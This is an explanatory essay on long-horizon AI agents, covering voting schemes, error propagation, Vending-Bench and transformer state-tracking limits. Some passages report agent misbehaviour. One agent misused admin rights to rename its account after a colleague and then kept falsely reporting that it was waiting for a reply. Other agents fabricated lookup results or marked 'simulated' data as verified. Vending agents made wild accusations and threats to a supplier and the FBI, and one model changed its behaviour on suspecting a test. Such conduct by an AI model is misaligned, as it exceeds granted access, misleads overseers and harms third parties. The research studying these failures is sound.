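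When p is below one half, voting makes errors more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when a lead of three is required, and less than 2% when a lead of ten is required. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color, 16% with 12 and none with 13. A method that succeeded over a million steps can thus fail on a task of fewer than 200, because a single hard step is enough to make it fail. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the related point that if voters' errors are correlated, the error rate of a majority never falls to zero, however many of them vote.

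Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model slightly more context. When its answers to a step disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The system then takes a vote on what these predictions imply for the current step. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 checkers from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens. On the hardest move of a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Starting earlier helped even though the current position contains all the information the step requires.

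### Divisible by context but not by time

MAKER's calls form a chain of 1,048,575 steps, because each step needs the position that the previous one produced. The votes on a single move can run at the same time, so the breadth is about three, and running more copies of the model would not save time. If each round of votes took five seconds, the chain would take about 61 days.

Yet each call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the last move, whereas a list of all earlier moves would reach about ten million tokens by the end. The task can therefore be split into calls with small contexts, but they must still run one after another, like the currency conversions that ten clerks could share without finishing any sooner. Starting afresh at each move also prevents self-conditioning, since the model never sees its earlier mistakes.

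This explains how a weaker model could succeed where stronger ones had failed. A model that writes out the whole solution has to work out the current position from its own growing output. MAKER keeps the position as externalized state, meaning information about progress stored outside the model's own computation, and checks it by voting at every step.

### Move 600,000 without the first 599,999

A worker who knows the right formula can compute any move directly from its number, without working through the earlier moves. When the move's number is written in binary, the number of zeros at the end identifies the disk. No zeros means disk 1, the smallest, one zero means disk 2, and so on. The digits to the left of the last 1, read as a binary number, give the number of times that disk has already moved. Each disk always goes around the pegs in the same direction, so this count also determines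 where it is.

With three disks, disks 1 and 3 go from A to C to B and back to A, while disk 2 goes from A to B to C. The complete solution is:

| Move | In binary | Disk | Its earlier moves | From → to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 | A → C |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | 0 | A → B |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 1 | C → B |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 0 | A → C |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 2 | B → A |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 1 | B → C |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | 3 | A → C |

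No row depends on the row above it, so seven workers could fill in one row each at the same time.

The same method works for 20 disks, except that odd-numbered disks now go from A to B to C and even-numbered disks go from A to C to B. Move 600,000 is 10010010011111000000 in binary. It ends in six zeros, so it moves disk 7. The digits before the last 1 make 4,687, the number of moves disk 7 has already made. That is 1,562 full circuits of the pegs plus one move, so disk 7 is on peg B and goes to peg C. Because each move can be worked out separately, a million workers could list the whole solution in about the time one worker needs for a single move.

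Meyerson and colleagues used a similar fact to measure error rates. Because the strategy determines every position in advance, they could compute positions from throughout the solution and send them to the model in one batch, without waiting for the model to reach them.

Listing the moves therefore has a depth of a million calls with MAKER's strategy, a single turn for an agent allowed to write and run a program, and a few arithmetic operations for someone with the formula. Someone moving real disks would still have to move them in order, but could know every move before starting. You can't tell from the step-by-step strategy that such a shortcut exists, so a long chain in one method is weak evidence that the task itself requires one.

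### What the models did not have to find out

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (following it), and they tested only execution. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 no strategy and had them make one move at a time with a tool that displayed the new position. The models started failing at smaller towers than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact size at which the models start to fail is uncertain.

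Together with the Apple results, this suggests that neither kind of help is enough by itself. Models given the algorithm still failed when they had to write one long answer, and models that could see every position still failed when they had to choose their own moves. MAKER provided both and added voting. Because these experiments used different models, they can't show how much each part contributed.

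MAKER also had a complete description of the situation at every step. An agent repairing a software system with hidden faults has no such description, and it may need a detail from many steps earlier that was not passed on. No move in the Hanoi run could reveal something that changed the plan, whereas a repair step might. Voting on repairs would also be harder, because MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and two good repairs of the same fault rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent.

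Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which agents divided multiplication problems themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. People already knew how to split up multiplication, however. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into such small steps, or for which finding the split would take too much computation.

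## A message sent to the wrong person: dependence on events many steps back

An AI agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then wrote a question addressed to Alex, sent it to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

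Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace the error to the agent's choice to rename an account instead of searching for one. Of the agent's 98 actions, only two, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent itself. Every turn of waiting relied on the message having reached Alex, and by the end that message was about 80 turns old. Evidence of the mistake appeared on the agent's screen twice, but the agent never acted on it.

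The assignment has a depth of about five: find Alex, ask, read the answer, copy the repository, start the server. The run was long only because the agent got stuck. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the damage, because the account would have kept its new name and the wrong colleague would still have received the message.

### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues then studied 95 other failed runs from two public collections. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder, produced 29 of them. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts, produced 59, and a mix of systems produced the other seven. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded where the earliest error that led to the failure occurred, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. Wang and colleagues did not measure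 how well these labels agree with those of human annotators using the same method. But people had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the error later than people had.

The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as the result of a lookup the agent never performed. Misread or dropped observations accounted for another 11%.

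The median distance from the error to the final symptom was 18 steps in the Magentic-One runs and five in the much shorter CaptainAgent runs. Agents typically passed the error on about five times along the way. In a short run, the error therefore moved almost step by step, which is closer to a chain than to a distant dependence. The longest distance was 126 steps. No error had more than eight recorded links, so the links in that run were at least 15 steps apart on average.

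In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In at least 60 runs, an agent had the information it needed and didn't use it, so better storage alone would not have helped. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents ignore such evidence and succeed anyway.

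Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards would have reached each error:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goals, limits and permissions fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
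| Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error | 37% |

These figures are judgments about what a safeguard could have seen, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The figure for judges is probably too high, because in a separate collection of 2,518 runs that Wang and colleagues cite, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of them. Restoring an earlier state did poorly because the fault was often in the plan or the task description, which the restored agent would have followed again.

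In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

Wang and colleagues describe a small model, with invented probabilities, that shows how much correction matters. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no correction, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of removing an existing error, about 60% survive. With correction, an error lasts 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or 3.3 steps on average. Without it, an error lasts 20 steps on average, which gives an early error many more chances to end the run.

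### Two shapes of task

Dependency distance is the gap between an event and the step that relies on it. It can be small even in a very long task. If each of a thousand steps needs only the result of the previous step, as in the Hanoi run, the depth is a thousand and the distance is one.

An agent organizing a conference might read at step 3 that a guest has a nut allergy, spend steps 4 to 89 on rooms, trains and name badges, and order dessert at step 90. Reading about the allergy and ordering dessert form a dependency chain of only two steps, but those steps are 87 apart.

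In the thousand-step task, the agent can throw away everything except the latest result, so the hard part is getting each step right. The dessert order takes almost no reasoning, but the agent must still have the note about the allergy, find it among everything it has read since, and realize that it matters now. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the allergy is about 87,000 tokens back. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier text as it produces each new token, and here it must give enough weight to one line among all the rest. Models can overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite.

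More reasoning at step 90 helps only if the agent can still access the fact. If the allergy has dropped out of the agent's history, the agent can't deduce it from the dessert menu. It could search its notes, but reading the menu wouldn't prompt it to do so.

### How distant facts get lost

The simplest cause is a full context window. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and many harnesses set a lower limit to save money. If a harness passes on only the latest 30,000 tokens, the mention of the allergy drops out of the context at about step 33.

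Many harnesses therefore summarize old history instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues point out that this lets a long task fit into a short context, at some risk to correctness. The model that writes the summary at step 30 has to predict what step 90 will need, and one guest's allergy may look like a minor detail. A summary can also change a fact while appearing to preserve it. Wang and colleagues give the example of "not checked" becoming "verified", which leaves no reason to check at a later step.

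Some systems also save memory by discarding part of what the model has computed about earlier tokens. They select what to keep using signals that don't measure how much a constraint matters to the task.

Notes outside the context window last longer, but they can go out of date. If the agent writes down a supplier's price in March and the supplier closes in May, the note remains but is no longer correct. Any budget based on it is also wrong, and correcting the note doesn't update the budget. Wang and colleagues propose storing each fact with its source, observation time and a list of the conclusions that depend on it, so that if the fact changes, all those conclusions can be invalidated. This takes extra storage and record-keeping, and it works only if the agent records which conclusions depend on the fact.

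### What the remedies cost

Better summaries are one remedy. Wang and colleagues describe ACON, a method that analyzes an agent's failures and uses them to revise the instructions for compressing its history. ACON cut the peak number of tokens by 26% to 54% and raised success rates on three benchmarks. Instructions learned from past failures may still miss a kind of detail that has never mattered before.

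An agent can check the environment again instead of relying on memory, though this takes extra tool calls. The agent in the chat could have opened the conversation and read the name at the top. But rechecking works only for facts the agent can still look up, and an agent that rechecked everything before each action would make little progress.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, shorten the distance instead. In task-decoupled planning, their method, a supervisor model divides the task into subtasks and draws a graph of which ones depend on which. The models that carry out a subtask see only its description, the results of the subtasks it depends on and their own actions so far. In the conference example, the allergy would go straight to the dessert subtask, without the 86 steps about trains and badges in between.

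On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the method used 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, which keeps revising one overall plan. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it answered 73% correctly, compared with 57% for Plan-and-Act. But ReAct, a simple loop that keeps the whole history, scored 72%, and Li and colleagues compared token use only with Plan-and-Act. In this test, the main benefit of narrower contexts was therefore lower token use than another planning method.

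The danger is that the supervisor leaves a dependence out of the graph. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. One subtask chooses the cities, then separate subtasks look for flights and hotels. The flight subtask found no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it considered other transport and left the hotel search unchanged. This saves work if the searches are independent, but they share a budget. If the new transport costs $300 more, the hotel subtask may choose a room the traveler can no longer afford.

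The supervisor reviews the graph after each batch of subtasks and might catch the conflict. Li and colleagues did not test hidden dependences, so this weakness is an inference from the design. Their results on 120 travel tasks don't show whether it exists. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the method met 32.5% of the hard constraints, about twice as many as ReAct, but produced only one plan that met every constraint. The other methods produced one or none with that model, so dividing the task can't be the main reason that complete plans were rare.

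### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep making simple decisions sensibly over a very long run. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, sets prices, and tells a helper agent when to restock the machine. Each run can last up to 2,000 messages, and most used around 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but can store notes in three kinds of database.

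In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods. One person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that collapsed.

The collapses usually began with a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the goods. Often they hadn't arrived yet, and the helper reported an error. The agent could have checked again that afternoon, but it often tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering goods that had arrived, and gave it one second to pay a refund. These agents remembered the date but misread it, and like the agent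 waiting for Alex Turner, they kept acting on the mistake.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the collapses happened because the models' context filled up. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history, the opposite of what we would expect if it were simply forgetting, though results varied widely between runs. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

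That correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days on average, long before its context filled up at 111 days. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. This still wouldn't show that forgetting stops sales, because a model that sends more messages per simulated day both fills its context and runs out of messages in fewer days. The models that stopped early are more informative. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling, on average, well before any history had dropped out of view, so a full context can't explain their typical failure.

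Agents now do far better on a harder version. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, they run the machine for a simulated year, in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers demand refunds. A run takes 2,000 turns, according to a slide from the AI Engineer (2026) conference, while the other benchmarks on the slide take 175 or fewer. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

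The early models used their tools less and less as the days went by. The best current models use them at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models. There is still much room to improve, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

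Memory seems to explain only part of this gap. Andon Labs says that models "misremember prices all the time", but also finds that the top models stand out for getting good prices from suppliers. The Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model suspected that it was in a test and placed small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices. A longer memory would not fix this, because it is a problem of judgment.

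A vending business doesn't separate distance from depth either. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. Each day's cash also depends on the day before, so the year forms a chain of hundreds of days. But the agent can look up its balance and stock at any time, so it doesn't have to remember that chain.

### Telling distance from depth

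Separating the two requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. Wang and colleagues propose varying the number of steps between when an agent observes a fact and when it uses it, under different ways of summarizing the history. In the conference example, the news of the allergy could arrive at step 3, 45 or 85 of the same 90 steps, leaving the work and the depth unchanged. If early news led to more bad desserts only when the harness summarized the history, the summaries would be the cause. If the same happened even with the full history in view, the likely cause would be attention.

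They have not run this experiment. Keeping the total length fixed would avoid the main weakness of LongDS-Bench, where large distances occur only late in a session. The running-total experiments come closer to the reverse test, since each step needed only the latest total. Accuracy still fell, and distance can't have caused those errors, although the growing conversation contributed to some of them.

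An easier test is to restart a failed run just before the step that went wrong and restate the distant fact in the prompt. If the agent now succeeds repeatedly where it used to fail repeatedly, it could already do the step, and the distance was the obstacle. SkillHorizon includes a similar comparison, in which agents that had lost earlier results nearly caught up once they could look them up again. Neither Vending-Bench nor the study of 95 failures includes such restarts. In most of those 95 runs, an agent already had the contradicting evidence in its input, so a restart would also have to show whether repeating a fact makes an agent act on it.

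## Tracking shuffled objects: what a transformer can compute in one pass

The agent that ordered dessert needed a single fact from 87 steps earlier. Someone watching a shell game needs every step. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and a performer keeps swapping two of them:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
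| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

State tracking means working out where things stand after a series of changes, such as the values of variables that a program keeps reassigning or the contents of a database after many edits. A model given a list of a thousand swaps can follow them in writing, but if it has to answer at once, how many it can track depends on how the network is built.

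### Wider but not deeper

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates all the lists at the same time, combining each list with information from the ones before it. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

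A longer list of swaps gives the network more positions to process but no more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but leaves its serial depth unchanged.

The swaps can be followed in fewer rounds than there are swaps if several workers combine them in parallel. In the example, one worker can combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement (position 1 goes to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2) while another combines the last two. Combining the two results gives the final order in two rounds instead of four. With this method, 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20. The fixed number of layers would not matter if the number of rounds were also fixed, but it still grows slowly with the number of swaps.

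### Can a fixed number of layers be enough?

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits. A circuit is a graph of gates, each of which computes something simple, such as whether all its inputs are true. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A complexity class contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit or computer can solve at every input length n. In the circuit classes used here, the number of gates may grow like n², n³ or another fixed power of n, but not like 2^n.

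| Class | Depth or time | Gates allowed | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Does any swap in the list involve position 1? |
| TC0 | Fixed depth | The same, plus "majority" gates that can count | Where do two cups end up? |
| NC1 | Depth grows with log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Where do five cups end up? |
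| P | Time polynomial in n | Any ordinary computer program | What does a given circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Tracking two cups is easy for TC0 because only whether the number of swaps is even or odd matters. After an even number, both cups are back where they started.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass of a transformer lies within TC0 if the network has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have about log n bits, where n is the input length. The main operation in a layer is a weighted average over many positions, which a few levels of counting gates can compute. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

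David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is "complete" for NC1, meaning that an AC0 circuit can turn every problem in NC1 into a shuffle of five objects. This works because shuffles can carry out logic. Let X rotate the cups in positions 1, 2 and 3 (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1), and let Y rotate those in positions 3, 4 and 5 in the same way. Doing X, doing Y, undoing X and then undoing Y leaves the cups that started in positions 2, 3 and 5 out of place. If X and its reversal are left out, Y is done and then undone, so every cup ends where it started. The same is true if Y and its reversal are left out. The cups therefore end up out of place only if X and Y both happen, which is the logical function AND.

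The result is another rotation of three cups, so it can serve as the X or Y of a larger combination. Each level of gates multiplies the number of moves by up to four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a shuffle of about n² moves. The construction needs five cups because with four or fewer, nested combinations soon leave every cup in place.

If a transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass, TC0 would contain everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. If they are right, any given transformer answering in one pass must fail on some sequences once the number of swaps is large enough.

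The limit doesn't depend much on the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than any practical network uses. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that in one pass such a network can compute only what AC0 circuits can. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long list has an odd or even number of swaps, so the network can't track even two cups through swap sequences of every length. This result doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, though the exact limit depends on how the network rounds its sums.

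### Has the 2026 wave of proofs settled it?

AI systems resolved many open questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but none of the best-known results separates TC0 from NC1. As of October 7, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles indicated such a separation.

Research on state tracking from November still treats TC0 ≠ NC1 as a conjecture. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, but their result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits work on true and false values. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proves that such circuits need slightly more than a linear number of gates to solve a certain problem.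 But that problem lies in AC0, so it can't separate TC0 from NC1, which both contain AC0.

A proof would have to rule out every fixed-depth circuit of every polynomial size, including designs nobody has thought of. Fortnow describes the same difficulty for P versus NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

Expert consensus is also weaker evidence than it was. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices, was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. If experts were also wrong about TC0, the theoretical barrier would disappear for networks whose precision grows with the input, but the AC0 result for fixed precision would still hold.

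### What writing adds

A model that writes before it answers runs a new pass for every token. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result that took every layer to compute is available at the first layer of the next pass. For the cups, the model can write ABCDE, BACDE, BCADE, ECADB, ECDAB. Each arrangement depends only on the one before it and the next swap, so a shallow network can compute each step, and the total depth of the computation grows with the number of swaps.

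Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. The model computes one gate per step and looks up that gate's inputs in the text it has already written. To track five cups, a number of steps proportional to n is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

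A few written steps add almost no serial depth. For 1,000 swaps, log₂ n is about ten, and ten symbols that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 different texts. A wide, shallow circuit could try all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. The text has to grow much faster than the logarithm of the input's length before it adds significant depth.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With steps, they learned the task even with very few layers. The models that wrote steps had also seen more information in training. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers gave other models every intermediate arrangement as an extra training target but had them answer without writing steps. These models also did badly.

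Shallow models with the extra targets handled moderately long lists on a similar task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by seven. Comparing the two tasks comes close to the experiment that the built benchmarks lacked, because both require one update per item and they differ mainly in unavoidable depth. The match is not exact, since a running remainder has seven possible values and five cups have 120 possible orders.

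He and colleagues tested whether the content of the text matters or only its length. They proved that replacing the written steps with filler or a restatement of the question limits accuracy to what a fixed-depth circuit can achieve. In their experiments, small transformers that wrote steps solved shuffles of every tested length, from 8 to 128 moves, but their accuracy fell to chance when the steps were erased. Models trained to write fewer steps than there were moves did not solve the task.

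Erasing the reasoning of larger open models lowered their accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, because the model could still find the answer among them in its final pass. The models therefore depend on what they write, but we can't conclude that the problems need a long chain of reasoning, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on them.

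### More layers, and problems that need more still

Letting the number of layers grow with the input length also removes the barrier. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that logarithmic growth is enough for a transformer to track five cups, or anything else with a fixed number of states. The number of rounds needed to combine swaps in pairs grows at the same rate. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a network that loops through the same layers a logarithmic number of times before writing anything can do more than one that writes the same number of steps.

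The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, so the theorem alone rules out little in practice. If combining one round of pairs took four layers, a 64-layer network could fit 16 rounds, enough for 65,536 swaps, and a 128-layer network could in principle handle about four billion. When a large model fails after a few dozen swaps, the more likely reason is that training didn't produce the right weights.

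Other problems seem to need far more depth. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, from a 2025 paper of that name, holds that some important problems, such as simulating physical systems, require many sequential steps that wider networks and more parallel hardware can't replace. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is a standard example. Nobody knows a general way to evaluate a very deep circuit in only a few rounds, and most complexity theorists think none exists. The running-total experiments, in which step-by-step reasoning beat a vote over parallel answers, gave a little evidence for the hypothesis.

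Some problems that look serial have shortcuts. One of Li and colleagues' tasks was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Because the divisor is prime, a solver can work out the total exponent for a thousand squarings first, and the whole job then takes about 20 squarings and at most about as many other multiplications. The version that cryptographers believe to be serial uses the product of two secret primes as the divisor. The formula for the Tower of Hanoi is also a shortcut of this kind.

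### Five cups with a script

An agent has a further option, which is to have an ordinary program do the serial part:

```
order = list("ABCDE")
for i, j in swaps:
    order[i-1], order[j-1] = order[j-1], order[i-1]
```

The program is equally short for a thousand swaps or a billion. The model needs only enough depth to write it, and the computer's processor supplies the rest. For 1,000 swaps, the three methods compare like this:

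| Method | Where the depth comes from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | The network's fixed layers | The model never learned to combine so many swaps |
| Written steps | About 1,000 arrangements, each based on the last | One slip makes all later arrangements wrong |
| Script | 1,000 operations by the processor, in one turn | The program misreads the list or has a bug |

The theorems assume that the model makes no errors, but in practice even rare errors add up over a thousand written updates. The script performs the same chain of updates almost without error, and its depth is one when measured in turns.

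Files also help by carrying the state from one call to the next. A million swaps may not fit into a model's context window, but an agent can read a thousand at a time and save the current order in a file. Only five letters have to pass from one batch to the next. MAKER did much the same with the positions of its disks.

This external state resembles the memory in the theoretical proofs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer with unlimited written steps can imitate any computer. To read a memory cell, the model searches its own text for the last value it wrote there. A file is simpler because it can hold just the latest value, though the agent still has to look in the right file and notice when the value is out of date.

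Agents can also shorten the chain by dividing the swaps among themselves. A thousand agents could each combine 1,000 of the million swaps into one rearrangement, and another agent could then combine the thousand results. The longest chain would have about 2,000 updates instead of a million. Agents can't shorten the chain this way if a task's steps don't combine as swaps do.

The script needs the meaning of each event in advance. If the list is in prose ("the cup on the far left goes next to the last one"), the model has to interpret the sentences first. It can interpret a thousand of them independently, and only composing the events is serial. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) separates these two steps. Language models usually read a single event correctly but have trouble composing many, so in the proposed system the model reads the events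 and an added "exact-state layer" tracks the result.

That division fails when the model can't interpret one event until it knows the result of the previous one, as with the encrypted instructions in the terminal audit. Files and scripts remove the limit on what an agent can compute in principle, but the agent still has to wait whenever a new observation must go back through the model.

### What trained models manage

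The theorems describe what some choice of weights could or couldn't do over all lengths. Training may fall far short of that. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has four kinds of updates with up to about 64,000 changes of state. In programming terms, they are:

- setting a variable once (x = 4);
- overwriting it with a new value (x = 2);
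- changing it according to its own value (x = x + 5);
- copying or swapping variables (x = y), which includes the five cups.

Transformers trained directly on the easiest kind failed on sequences longer than those in training, although this task is well within the theoretical limits of a fixed-depth network. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two kinds, but did worse on the other two as the sequences got longer, and scored close to zero on the hardest problems. The conjecture about NC1 can't explain failures on the third kind, which is in TC0. It could explain failures on the fourth kind only if the models wrote very little before answering, because writing out steps removes the barrier.

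The limit is also specific to the architecture. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network, carries a running state from each token to the next, and one version can in theory track any system with a fixed number of states in a single pass. In StateBench, networks with recurrent parts generalized to much longer sequences on the first three kinds, and to a limited degree on the fourth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* had predicted that any network parallel enough to train at massive scale would probably face limits like the transformer's. Gated DeltaNet suggests that some of the serial depth lost to parallelism can be recovered.

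He and colleagues show that, for five objects, the limit applies to typical shuffles as well as the worst case. If TC0 and NC1 differ, one pass does essentially no better than guessing on random shuffles that are long enough, whatever the training method. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens for a particular model. In their experiments with small networks, accuracy without written steps collapsed as the shuffles got longer, though networks with more layers could handle longer shuffles before this happened.

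Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured depth within one pass using a simpler chain. In the Depo task, a model sees a scrambled list of links, such as 7 → 3, 9 → 4 and 3 → 9, and must name the item a given number of hops from a starting point. Three hops from 7, for example, lead to 4. The tasks had up to 375 items with up to eight hops, or up to 125 items with up to 16 hops. The models had to answer directly, because writing out each stop first would turn the task into one-hop lookups.

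Small models learned to make several hops internally when their training included enough examples of intermediate difficulty. Adding "Canon layers", which mix each token's representation with those of its near neighbors, at least doubled the number of hops transformers could handle. But models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, did no better than chance on two hops. Allen-Zhu attributes these failures mostly to the training data. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model has learned to do in one pass.

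Internal depth still matters for a model that can write out intermediate steps, because the total number of steps it covers is the number it writes multiplied by the number it can take internally for each one. In Allen-Zhu's example, a model that can take four internal steps for each of eight written steps covers 32 in total. A model that can take only one internal step per written step would have to write 32.

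*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) examines how agents use their layers over several turns of research, coding and work with tables. It measures how much skipping one layer at a time changes the later layers and the model's predictions. In the first turn of a coding run by a Qwen3 model, skipping most of the middle and deep layers had little effect on later text. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 mattered much more. The pattern also appeared when Qwen3 processed runs produced by another model, Minimax, so it wasn't just a response to the model's own writing style.

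Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more of their depth as the reasoning becomes more complex. But the input also gets longer with every turn, and their measure of how layers affect each other is the largest effect found at any position in the text. A longer text has more positions where a large effect could occur, even if the reasoning is no harder. Padding the first turn with irrelevant text until it was as long as the fourth would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

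## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized twice: dozens of agents, then a thousand

In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had teams of agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check, first with dozens of agents and then with a thousand. The agents could divide the work because an agent can show that a theorem follows from a lemma, a smaller result used along the way, before anyone has proved the lemma. Similarly, a worker can combine the last 500 swaps of a shell game without knowing where the cups stood after the first 500. The two runs give some idea of what extra agents can do for one very large job.

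### Proofs that a computer can check

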